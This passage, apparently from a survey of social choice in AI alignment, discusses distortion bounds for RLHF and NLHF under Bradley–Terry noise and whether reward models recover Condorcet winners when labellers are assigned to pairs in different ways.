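Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, look for guarantees that hold in every population. They suppose that each person gives each response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

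$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(y)-u(y'))}}.$$

Each person has a separate Bradley–Terry model, and a larger $\beta$ makes people more likely to choose the response they value more. The *distortion* of an alignment method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest.

Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose four fifths of a population give $y_1$ a utility of 0.2 and $y_2$ a utility of 0, while the rest give $y_1$ a utility of 0 and $y_2$ a utility of 1. With $\beta = 5$, $y_1$ wins 59 percent of comparisons, so fully optimised RLHF and NLHF both choose it. But its average utility is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for $y_2$, so the ratio is 1.25.

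Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

or about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$, even with unlimited people. NLHF attains this bound. For large $\beta$, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. If the policy must also stay close to the original model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while the NLHF guarantee remains about $\beta/2$.

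This is an argument for NLHF that does not require cycles to be common. It also uses a worst case validly, because a limit on the loss in the worst population limits the loss in any real population that fits the model. The result for RLHF is weaker evidence, since it shows only that RLHF would do badly in some population. Distortion measures average utility, not variety, and a policy that always gives the same response can have the highest possible average.

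The guarantee itself assumes that people's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes. In the classical setting, where people always choose the response they value more, the worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for randomised methods.

Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses in the data. Different labellers may judge different pairs, and the results may contain cycles. They prove that the fitted reward model then gives a Condorcet winner the highest score whenever one exists, and recovers the whole order if there is no cycle. This works because every recorded preference is unanimous, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beats. They offer the result as an explanation for the practical success of RLHF.

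When only one labeller judges each pair, the "majority" on that pair is a single person's opinion. If the population splits 60–40, the recorded preference is the minority's 40 percent of the time. The theorem also does not show that winners are common. If the population satisfies IC and a different labeller judges each pair, the results are independent coin tosses, and the probability that one of nine responses beats all the others is $9/2^8$, or 3.5 percent. If one labeller ranks all nine, there is always a winner. The frequency of winners therefore depends on how developers assign comparisons to labellers and on what the labellers prefer.

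When several labellers judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose recording only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already do this. In the earlier example with five labellers, ordinary RLHF chooses $y_1$ although a majority prefers $y_3$ to each alternative. Recording only majorities gives $y_3$ two wins, $y_1$ one and $y_2$ none, so $y_3$ gets the highest score. If its scores can be adjusted freely, a reward model can identify any response that a majority prefers to each alternative. This removes one of the advantages that Liu and colleagues claim for NLHF.

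An LLM can give varied responses even when a Condorcet winner exists. Xiao and colleagues also suggest a policy that gives each response roughly as often as labellers rank it first. If 51 percent of labellers rank $y_1$ first and 49 percent rank $y_2$ first, unregularised NLHF always gives $y_1$, while this policy gives $y_2$ almost half the time. A developer who wants an LLM to reflect minority preferences could aim for such a policy directly, whether or not Condorcet winners are rare.
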